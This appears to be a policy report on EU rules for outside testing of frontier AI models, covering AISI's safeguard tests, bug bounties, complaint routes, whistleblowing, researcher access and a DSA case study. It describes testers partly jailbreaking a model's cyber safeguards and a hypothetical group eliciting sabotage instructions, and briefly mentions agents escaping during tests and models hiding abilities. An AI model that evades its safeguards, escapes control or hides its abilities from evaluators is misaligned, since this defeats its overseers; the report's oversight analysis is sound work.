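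AISI's extract also qualifies the claim about cyber safeguards. Within hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. AISI was still testing when the model was released, and it warned that the time it needed did not measure how robust the safeguards were. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak" before launch. This is compatible with AISI's findings because Anthropic uses the term for an attack that unlocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Someone who read only the statement could easily think that no tester had got past the safeguards at all.

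The bug bounty has a similar limitation. In its public part, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable. They made about 100,000 attempts, and two attacks succeeded, each on a single task. The private competition on Fable had 2,000 submissions and no successes. Neither group could use an API to automate their attacks, as a determined criminal would.

Readers also need to follow later versions. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the card's opening summary, which had called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" when the detailed section called it "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, dated 1 September, raised the rating to "low" and cited disclosures of incidents. Someone who compared the original June summary with the September card without seeing the changelog would have missed the increase.

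### Disclosing the choices behind a claim

Even a complete set of results leaves out some of the decisions that produced the conclusion. In November 2026 Martino Lena proposed that the next revision of the Code should make providers disclose these decisions in a common format. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life that require a judgement science alone can't settle. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would classify each of their decisions under this taxonomy and give the principle behind it, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

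One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses a dangerous task, which could mean that it won't help or that it can't. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which made missing a danger less likely but risked overstating the model's ability. This was sensible, and OpenAI disclosed it to some extent. But a reader who doesn't know about it might compare Astra's score with that of another company's model, for which refusals counted as failures, and conclude that Astra is more dangerous when only the scoring differs.

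The documents for Fable 5 contain a similar choice. Anthropic couldn't say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. It was also uncertain about novel weapons, but concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. There may be good reasons for the difference, and Anthropic still added new restrictions on advanced biology. The taxonomy would require Anthropic to record both decisions under the same heading, such as "how we treat borderline evidence", and explain why they differ.

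The main benefit would be that the AI Office could compare companies, see which ones regularly resolve doubts in favour of release, and ask why. Martino Lena points out that a first version could start from documents that companies have already published. The weakness is that a company can justify almost any decision with a respectable principle after the fact. To limit this, providers could record their most important choices before they see the test results.

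Publishing the taxonomy also wouldn't guarantee that providers' answers are public. If providers included them only in the Model Report, Article 78's confidentiality rules would apply, and a journalist would have to request them from the Commission. Most of the answers could safely appear in the published summary. Knowing that a company counts refusals as successes, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model.

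## What can researchers and civil society do under the AI Act?

Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps in providers' public documents by testing the models. But the AI Act gives universities, newspapers and campaign groups no right to apply for access to a model or to see the provider's assessment of its risks. They can test the public product like any customer, but they need the provider's consent for anything more.

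The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets approved researchers apply for data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, compared the two laws and found no similar provision in the AI Act. This surprised them because the AI Act's preamble says that researchers should be able to use high-quality data to assess high-risk AI systems.

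### The argument for independent audits

Hartmann and colleagues argue that audits by a company or its contractors mostly show whether the company followed a known standard. A company can learn to satisfy a standard without reducing the harm, and new technology arrives faster than standards for it. They cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose fraud several audits missed before journalists exposed it.

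Some argue that researchers and campaigners who work closely with affected people know better where to look for failures in AI systems. They cite Gender Shades, a study that tested commercial facial analysis software through its ordinary public interface. Several such products worked better for Black women after the study appeared. The US standards institute's regular tests of facial recognition had not measured differences between demographic groups.

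These examples support access for outsiders, but mostly for questions about bias. Bias shows up in a system's ordinary answers, and in Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment, extra queries helped more than deeper access. A newspaper with a public account would find it much harder to judge whether a model makes a biological attack easier. The recommendations also focus more on high-risk systems, such as software that scores welfare claimants, than on general-purpose models.

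Hartmann and colleagues answer some objections to outside scrutiny better than others. Confidentiality agreements and anonymised data can reduce the risk of leaks. Another objection is that a campaign group might choose whichever measure makes a product look worst. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check the result and that such groups have reputations to protect. But those researchers would also need access, and an alarming finding can bring a campaign group donations as well as criticism. Hartmann and colleagues accept that outsiders can't do this work without proper funding.

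Since 2024 the EU has introduced some of what they asked for. It now protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Code of Practice contains a limited form of researcher access. But when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it did not add a right of access for researchers or a safe harbour, which would protect people who test in good faith from lawsuits and account bans.

### Complaints about systems and complaints about models

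Outsiders can use these routes today:

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint | Anyone | AI systems | Whether the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Article 89 complaint | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Models | The same, plus a hearing before the Commission closes a case that the complaint started |
| Informal evidence | Anyone | Anything | Possibly nothing |
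| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the provider | Models, and systems the AI Office supervises | Feedback, normally within three months |
| Evaluator access under the Code | Independent evaluators the provider selects | Models with systemic risk | Their own test results |

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator. Complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises directly go to the Office instead. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is the online form for these complaints. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the suspected breach in detail.

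The form excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. A consumer group can therefore use it to complain that a company's chatbot doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine, but not that the same company skipped its tests for biological risk. Article 85 refers to any infringement of the Act, so the group could argue that the form is too narrow. But market surveillance authorities don't supervise models, because Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

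According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can respond to a complaint about a system by demanding documents, inspecting the company's premises and ordering the company to explain how the system works. If the company doesn't cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office must also publish the main content of any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding. The Commission has no such duty when it evaluates a model.

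But the complainant can't force the AI Office to do any of this, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply. By contrast, a national authority with good reason to suspect a breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it. A campaign group with strong evidence might therefore achieve more by persuading a national regulator than by submitting a complaint itself.

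Under Article 89, only downstream providers, meaning those whose AI systems are built on a model, can complain about the model itself. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about any breach of Articles 53 to 55, including a poor risk assessment. The downstream provider has to explain why it qualifies and send a signed form with enough information for the Commission to assess the claim.

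Few companies may want to file a complaint. The marketing news site PPC Land points out in *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* that the accused provider can read the file when it defends itself. The complainant may depend on that provider for its whole product. The complainant also sees little more of the provider's risk assessment than the public does, so it may struggle to show that the assessment was poor.

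### Sending evidence informally

A researcher is free to email a finding to the AI Office, which can act on it directly, or to a member of the scientific panel, who could use it in a qualified alert.

An email to the AI Office is more likely to lead to a private conversation with the company than to a formal case. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these fall short. A dialogue may get a fault fixed faster than a formal case, but the person who sent the evidence has no right to know that the dialogue took place or what the company said.

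When signatories to the Code identify a model's risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel, including outside evidence that the AI Office passes on. They don't have the same explicit duty to consider evidence that a university sends them directly, although the Code lists user feedback and work with academics and civil society among its examples of monitoring after release.

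### Whistleblowing

A provider's employees may see evidence that outside researchers cannot, such as a test result that the company left out of its Model Report. In July 2025 the chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for a dedicated channel for whistleblower reports, and the AI Office opened one four months later. This channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lets people with a professional connection to a provider send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox.

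The Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is open to contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The AI Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Someone who works for an evaluator hired by a provider could probably use the tool to report that the provider had hidden a bad result, but a researcher who is only a paying customer probably couldn't.

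Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for people working in AI, explain that an employer may not dismiss, demote or harass someone for making a report. If the employer takes action against that person, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds for suspecting a breach, but they don't have to turn out to be right. They may reveal trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

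The directive protects people who go straight to a journalist only in limited circumstances, for instance if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities are colluding with the company. Otherwise, it protects them for going public only if they have first reported the breach and nobody has acted on it adequately in time.

The largest gap in whistleblower protection is geographical, because many of the people who build frontier models work in the United States. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), they can use the AI Office's whistleblowing tool, but the EU protects them against retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts. For everyone else, the main safeguard is confidentiality. Three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing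 identifying details with third parties. The Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, approves of these rules, but it advised the AI Office on them and acknowledges that it can't verify how they work in practice.

The AI Office also uses the tool to invite reports of anything that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, even if it breaks no rule. The directive does not clearly protect everyone who makes such reports. Koivula and Koch are unsure whether it covers reports about risks from models that a company uses only internally, which are among the hardest for outsiders to see. They also warn that some countries have written the directive into national law poorly. The directive protects individuals who help whistleblowers, but not organisations such as campaign groups.

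### Free access after release

The closest thing to researcher access in the EU's rules for general-purpose models is Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, on monitoring after release. As set out in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
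- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests;
- the chains of thought of both versions, where available.

This is much more than a paying customer gets, but the measure doesn't mention token probabilities, activations or internal documents, so evaluators can't insist on them. A provider can give access through an interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the weights.

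Evaluators apply to the provider, which must publish "suitable criteria" for judging applications, so anyone can check whether a signatory has opened such a scheme. The provider may reasonably set stricter criteria for the version with fewer safeguards, since it is more dangerous. But the measure sets no deadline for answering applicants, doesn't require the provider to give reasons and includes no appeal. A provider could reject its best-known critic and accept three friendlier groups. To challenge the decision, the critic would have to persuade the AI Office that the criteria or the number of evaluators were inadequate.

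Because the exemption for similarly safe models applies to each risk separately, a provider might let evaluators test a model for cyberattack risks but not for biological risks.

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing an account would be technical retaliation. The promise has five conditions. Evaluators must:

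- not deliberately disrupt the model's service without permission;
- not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as legally possible;
- not deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing flaws.

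The third condition could cause disputes, because testing for dangerous abilities means trying to obtain dangerous answers. A provider might argue that getting the model to write a working cyberattack is itself a significant risk. The more sensible reading is that evaluators breach the condition only if they use or spread the result, but the Code doesn't state this explicitly.

Under the disclosure procedure, the provider can't delay or block publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. Evaluators hired before a model's release don't have this guarantee.

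These commitments bind only companies that have signed the safety chapter, which Meta has not. They are also clearest for evaluators the provider has selected. A researcher who finds a fault through an ordinary account can't rely on them.

### The legal risks of uninvited testing

Researchers without an invitation from the provider first face its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards and restrict the automated collection of answers. A serious test may require both. The provider can respond by closing the account, which takes almost no effort and may end the study.

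A company can also threaten to sue. In 2021 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was studying Instagram's algorithm with data that volunteers had donated, but it shut the project down after threats from Facebook, Instagram's owner, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. A small organisation may give up even if it would probably win in court, because it can't afford the legal fees.

Researchers who test models could also break hacking law. EU countries must make it a crime to intentionally enter a computer system without permission by breaking a security measure, at least when the case isn't minor. It is unclear whether a model's filters count as a security measure, though typing a jailbreak into one's own account is very different from stealing a password. The legal risk is greater if the test gives an AI agent a chance to reach other people's systems.

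Copyright law affects researchers who collect large amounts of material or test whether a model reproduces books. EU law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't remove that right. Newspapers and many campaign groups rely on a weaker exception, which copyright owners can opt out of. Getting around technical copy protection can be unlawful in itself.

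A safe harbour would remove some of these risks. Hartmann and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers, non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists who audit in good faith, follow established standards and report their findings accurately. They also want the law to permit responsible web scraping for audits. For language models, the safe harbour should also protect auditors from account bans, because a researcher who has lost access can't check whether a fix works.

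Two of their conditions could cause problems. As they argue elsewhere in the same work, established standards may not exist for a new kind of model. And if protection depends on accurate findings, a researcher could be sued over an honest statistical mistake. It would be better to require a documented method, reasonable precautions and prompt correction of errors.

Unlike a law, a company's promise also can't bind public prosecutors, copyright owners or other companies whose systems a test affects. Even a law would probably not excuse researchers who generate material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. A safe harbour by itself doesn't give anyone deeper access to the model.

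### What open-weight models can replace

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing a model whose weights anyone can download. They don't need an account, and the provider can't see their prompts or change the model halfway through the study. They can also read activations, remove safeguards and share the exact version with others who want to repeat the experiment. But the licence still applies, and running a large model takes expensive hardware.

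Testing open models helps researchers develop test methods and find types of failure that closed models may share. An attack that succeeds on an open model gives researchers a reason to try it on a closed one. But it doesn't show that the closed model has the same fault, because the provider may have trained it differently or added filters around it. A closed model may also be vulnerable to an attack that fails on an open one.

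Testing open-weight models is least helpful for judging a particular company's risk assessment. If a provider claims that its closed model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, someone has to test that model to check the claim. Remedies also differ, because a provider can add a filter to a closed model for every user at once but can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

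### A university group finds a dangerous failure

Suppose a university group with ordinary paid accounts finds that an unusual style of conversation gets a closed model to explain how to sabotage a water treatment plant. The style works in 30 of 100 attempts. The provider has signed the Code's safety chapter. The group wants the provider to fix the fault and also wants to publish a paper.

The group should stop testing once it has enough evidence, and store the answers securely. It needs to record the prompts, dates and model version, because the provider may change the model at any time. A water engineer should confirm that the instructions would work, since the provider could otherwise dismiss them as plausible but wrong.

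The provider hasn't accepted the group as an evaluator under Measure 3.5, so the promise not to retaliate doesn't apply. The group should therefore ask for the same terms in writing before it reveals how it tested the model. If the provider agrees and the group sends the full details on Monday 11 January 2027, thirty business days later is 22 February, ignoring public holidays. If the provider refuses, the group and the university's lawyers will have to decide whether to send the details anyway and risk losing the accounts.

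The group also wants to report the fault to the AI Office. An Article 85 complaint is a poor fit because the fault concerns the model's systemic risks, which the complaint form excludes. Article 89 lets downstream providers complain, but the group's test software doesn't make it one because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. If the university library offers students an assistant built on the same model, the university might qualify. It would have to argue that the provider had broken Article 55. One jailbreak wouldn't prove a breach, because the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate risks, not to prevent every failure.

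Emailing the evidence to the AI Office is quicker, and the Office can raise it with the provider the same week. The provider doesn't have to file a serious incident report, because nobody has been harmed, but it must reassess the model if the finding materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If managers ignore the finding, the group can't use the whistleblower tool, but an employee who knows about the finding could.

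After three weeks the provider announces a fix. The group repeats its 100 attempts and gets no dangerous answers. If the attempts are independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 3% for those prompts, with 95% confidence. When the group changes the wording, 12 of 100 attempts produce dangerous answers. The provider has blocked the original wording without removing the underlying fault. The group could discover this only because it still had its accounts.

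The group sends the new results to the provider and the AI Office. The provider could argue that the 30 days start again for the new prompts, so the group leaves them out of its paper. On 22 February it publishes the original success rate, the model version, the dates and the provider's response, and states that the first fix was incomplete. It withholds all the prompts and the sabotage instructions. Other researchers can't fully repeat the experiment from the paper, but the AI Office can, because the group has sent it everything.

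## What does the Digital Services Act add for researchers?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers the right to apply for data that a company holds but doesn't publish, which the AI Act does not. This right applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services, which now has 28 entries. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties for listed services, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

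### A yearly cycle

Under Article 34 of the DSA, a company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the pre-launch assessment to matter more for AI services than for older platforms, because AI services change their models and features so often.

"Systemic risk" means something different in the Digital Services Act than in the AI Act. In the Digital Services Act, it covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). These risks come from a service that millions of people use, whereas those in the AI Act come from what the most capable models can do.

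Article 35 requires the company to mitigate the risks it finds, for instance by changing how the service ranks content. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks every year whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as under the Code of Practice, but the DSA has firmer rules on independence. Auditors may not sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the audit isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.

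Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment, the audit report and its response to the audit within three months of receiving the report. The company may remove confidential material, but it must send the full versions to the Commission and its national regulator and explain the removals.

Publication can still take a long time. The first platforms joined the list in April 2023 and published their first reports in November 2024. At that pace, OpenAI's first risk assessment would become public in spring 2028. OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it describes by then.

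### Public and non-public data

Article 40 gives researchers two separate rights:

| | Publicly accessible data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts that anyone can see, collected in bulk | How often users click on a link |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can qualify | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
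| Who receives the application | The company | A national regulator |
| Time for a decision | "Without undue delay" | Normally 80 working days |

Under both rights, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. They don't have to be based in the EU. A civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

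The right to access public data is more useful for studying social networks than chatbots. X has billions of public posts, but most ChatGPT conversations are private, and the model writes a new answer to each question. It isn't clear whether researchers can demand a way to collect those answers in bulk. GESIS's *Google Google Search Data Catalogue* (2026) records that Google Search gives approved researchers an interface for retrieving search results, which is a useful precedent.

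### An application, step by step

Suppose a media research group at a German university wants to know how often users open the news sites that ChatGPT cites. Only OpenAI has this data, so the group needs vetted access.

The group applies through an EU portal, either to the German regulator or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for ChatGPT because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland. If the group applies in Germany, the German regulator writes an initial assessment and forwards the file. The Irish regulator makes the decision and accepts documents only in English or Irish.

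The researchers have to show that:

- they belong to a research organisation;
- they are independent of commercial interests (disclosing a conflict isn't enough);
- they have disclosed who funds the research;
- they can protect the data;
- the data and the period they ask for are necessary and proportionate;
- the project will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess the company's mitigation;
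- they will publish the results free of charge.

If the group applies on 18 January 2027, it can expect a decision by about mid-May, though the regulator may take longer if it explains why. If the group passes every test, the regulator sends OpenAI a "reasoned request". The request specifies the data, the date from which OpenAI must provide it, and the method, such as a file transfer or a secure system from which the researchers can't copy anything.

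OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because providing it would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It also has to propose an alternative, such as weekly totals instead of individual clicks. The regulator decides on the proposal, and the two sides can go to mediation if they still disagree. A company that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may have to challenge the request in an Irish court, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

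For researchers, the great advantage over the Code's access scheme is that a regulator, not the company, decides who gets in.

A group granted access may use the data only for the approved project and may not show it to peer reviewers. A new team member or a second project requires another application.

### How much of ChatGPT does the designation cover?

The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web when it answers. The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The designation is based on an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of the search function over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the figure and that the Commission's list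 is not an endorsement of the method used to calculate it.

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. A teenager might talk to ChatGPT about self-harm every night for a month without it ever searching the web. Whether OpenAI has to assess that risk depends on how far the designation extends beyond search.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point to Snapchat as an argument for reading ChatGPT's designation narrowly, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. But the ChatGPT decision doesn't appear to separate the functions, and Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", which they say arguably include the chat function. Even if it isn't included, they argue, OpenAI's assessment has to consider how the model's training and its choice of sources affect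 the answers people get.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), an earlier legal argument for designation, gives the narrow reading some support. It argued that the Commission should classify chatbots by what they do rather than by whether they return a list of links, but to fit ChatGPT into the DSA's categories, it treated the search function separately from the rest of the product.

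The broader reading seems better for the chat function. The same model answers in the same window whether or not it searches, and users may not notice the difference. Assessing only the answers that used a search would also make it hard to study harms that build up over a long conversation. But no court has ruled on this, and OpenAI could also challenge its designation. Zalando and Amazon lost such challenges in the EU's General Court, and both have appealed.

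The designation could also affect OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Under recital 118, the provider of a model embedded in a designated service should be presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, except for significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI might therefore argue that its DSA assessment already covers voter manipulation. It would have a much weaker argument for agents that escape during internal tests, because nobody uses those agents through ChatGPT.

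### Data about a service is not access to a model

The DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service and the AI Act regulates the model beneath it, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* explains. A researcher could still try to use Article 40 of the DSA to get access to the model, by arguing that its weights are data because they are numbers in a file. Neither the article nor its detailed rules define "data", as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*, and the Irish regulator accepts applications for any type of data.

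A request for the model's weights would probably fail. The researcher would have to show that studying the service's risks requires the weights, but queries or usage records would answer most questions about those risks. OpenAI would also have unusually strong security and trade-secret grounds to object.

A researcher has to run a model to test it for dangerous capabilities. Article 40(4) lets researchers see data the company holds, but it doesn't require the company to host a new experiment. If OpenAI has never run a particular test, it can truthfully reply that it has no results to share.

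Records of tests that OpenAI has already run are a more realistic request. Researchers have asked for the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a feature and compares what they do. For ChatGPT, such results might show whether a warmer tone makes people spend more time with it. According to the text on Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the DSA also requires companies to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, but only to regulators.

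### What the published reports contain

The reports published so far give some idea of what to expect from OpenAI. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examined this year's risk assessments and audits, not all of which were out by 1 December, and found them long, legalistic and hard to understand. The reports show how companies perform against the DSA's list of risks, but not whether users are safe.

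Generative AI now appears throughout the assessments. Google added the risks of people using AI while thinking about suicide and of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X's assessment shows that a company can cover a risk while saying little about its own part in it. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, created such images.

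The figures can be hard to interpret too. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos it missed, a reader can't tell what share it caught.

At least one auditor has openly contradicted the company that paid it. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. The auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore reach a negative conclusion about a company that pays it, though one case can't show how often auditors are lenient with clients. The repeated rating also shows that a company can go a year after a negative audit without fixing the problem.

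The Commission can apply stronger pressure, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. This is an important precedent for AI companies because the Commission punished a poor risk assessment and not only the harm itself. The fine came two years after Temu's designation.

### No approved applications by September

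No researcher had obtained data through vetted access by 16 September 2026, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In Germany, six of the eight applications received by the end of 2025 were later withdrawn.

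*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for data access. A team at two Dutch universities wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven tests. The team hadn't proved that its members were university researchers, because the documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages.

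Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They wrote the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal filing that the company could challenge in court. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should do better. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on this procedure, and a small campaign group without a data protection officer or a legal department will find it harder still. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve data protection and legal specialists from the start and to treat the application as the university's, not their own.

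### The decision against X

Researchers have had somewhat more success getting public data, but results vary widely by company. X rejected about three-quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to another set of conference notes on Snurblog, Bruns's site.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on a US congressional committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision in detail. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which has tried to get data from X, but much of the evidence the paper describes comes from X's own documents.

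For five months after the right took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked on applications, all part-time. Researchers whom X turned away could buy equivalent data for at least $5,000 a month.

The Commission's decision settles several points in researchers' favour. A company may not reject applicants for public data because they have no institution or live outside the EU, and it may not charge them if it offers no free alternative. Researchers can study how people use a service as well as how the company designed it. A company may not use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. They don't need to ask the company first, though it may block them until they show that they qualify.

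The X decision on scraping could remove one legal risk for researchers who test ChatGPT uninvited. If ChatGPT's answers count as publicly accessible data, OpenAI couldn't use its contract to forbid a qualified researcher from collecting them automatically. The decision wouldn't clearly protect a researcher who tries to break the model's safeguards, because it concerned data that was already open to view.

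In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for improving researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Even if X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years for access they have been entitled to since 2023.

### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

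The closest precedent for a ChatGPT study is a request for data about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. AlgorithmWatch applied to the German regulator for this data in October 2025, the week vetted access became available. The group explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. If most people stop there, news organisations could lose the traffic that pays for their reporting.

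The group had already tested the summaries from outside Google. In September 2025, several summaries still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. Anyone with a browser could find that error, but only Google knows how many users saw it and how many then checked another site.

The Commission says Google assessed the risks of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. AlgorithmWatch complains that outsiders couldn't see what the assessment contained.

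The study seems not to have started. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but Weller said 12 days later that no application had succeeded. AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request. It has been waiting since February 2024, when it first applied for data on chatbots and elections, 20 months before the procedure was ready.

### Which questions about ChatGPT can researchers answer?

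The DSA is most useful for questions about how people use ChatGPT and what it shows them:

| Question | Best route | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| How often do users open the news sites that ChatGPT cites? | Vetted access | Good, if OpenAI records the clicks |
| Which sources does it favour in answers about elections? | Public data, or ordinary queries | Good, if researchers can collect answers in bulk |
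| How does it respond when teenagers mention self-harm? | Vetted access, with strong privacy protection | Depends on whether the chat function is covered |
| Did a change in tone make users more dependent on it? | Vetted access to OpenAI's own tests | Same, and only if OpenAI ran such a test |
| Could the model help an amateur make a biological weapon? | None under Article 40 | Needs new tests without safeguards |
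| Does the model hide its abilities when someone tests it? | None under Article 40 | May need access to its internal workings |
| Did OpenAI follow its own Framework before release? | None under Article 40 | The evidence goes to the AI Office |

A researcher might get around some of these limits by asking for OpenAI's existing records. For example, if ChatGPT's filters flag requests for help with weapons, the number of flagged requests could be relevant to public security. Such records would show how often people ask for this help and how often the filters respond, but not whether the answers that got past the filters would have worked.

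The route also covers very few AI companies. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to join the list in its own right, although researchers can also request data about AI features inside other listed services, such as AI Overviews in Google Search or Grok on X. Anthropic's Claude isn't on the list, so researchers have no comparable right to data about it. The DSA selects services by their number of users, but a model with very few users can still pose a serious cyber or biological risk.

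## Which new access rights and disclosures would close the gaps?

The AI Act could let researchers test AI models by giving them an access right similar to the one in the Digital Services Act, which doesn't cover such testing. Other proposals would send auditors into AI companies, change who pays the auditors, place evaluators inside the companies, or make more of the results public.

### A right of access for vetted researchers

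The right of access that Hartmann and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have to go further than the DSA's, because AI providers would need to host new experiments as well as hand over existing data. A regulator, most likely the AI Office, would approve the researchers and decide what access their question requires. A group studying cyberattacks might get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, through an interface on the provider's servers.

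Computing power would be a large part of the cost of testing. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the UK institute's simulated network cost a median of $168 each, so 100 similar runs would cost about $17,000. A university could pay that from a research grant, but many campaign groups couldn't, so the access right would have to include some free use.

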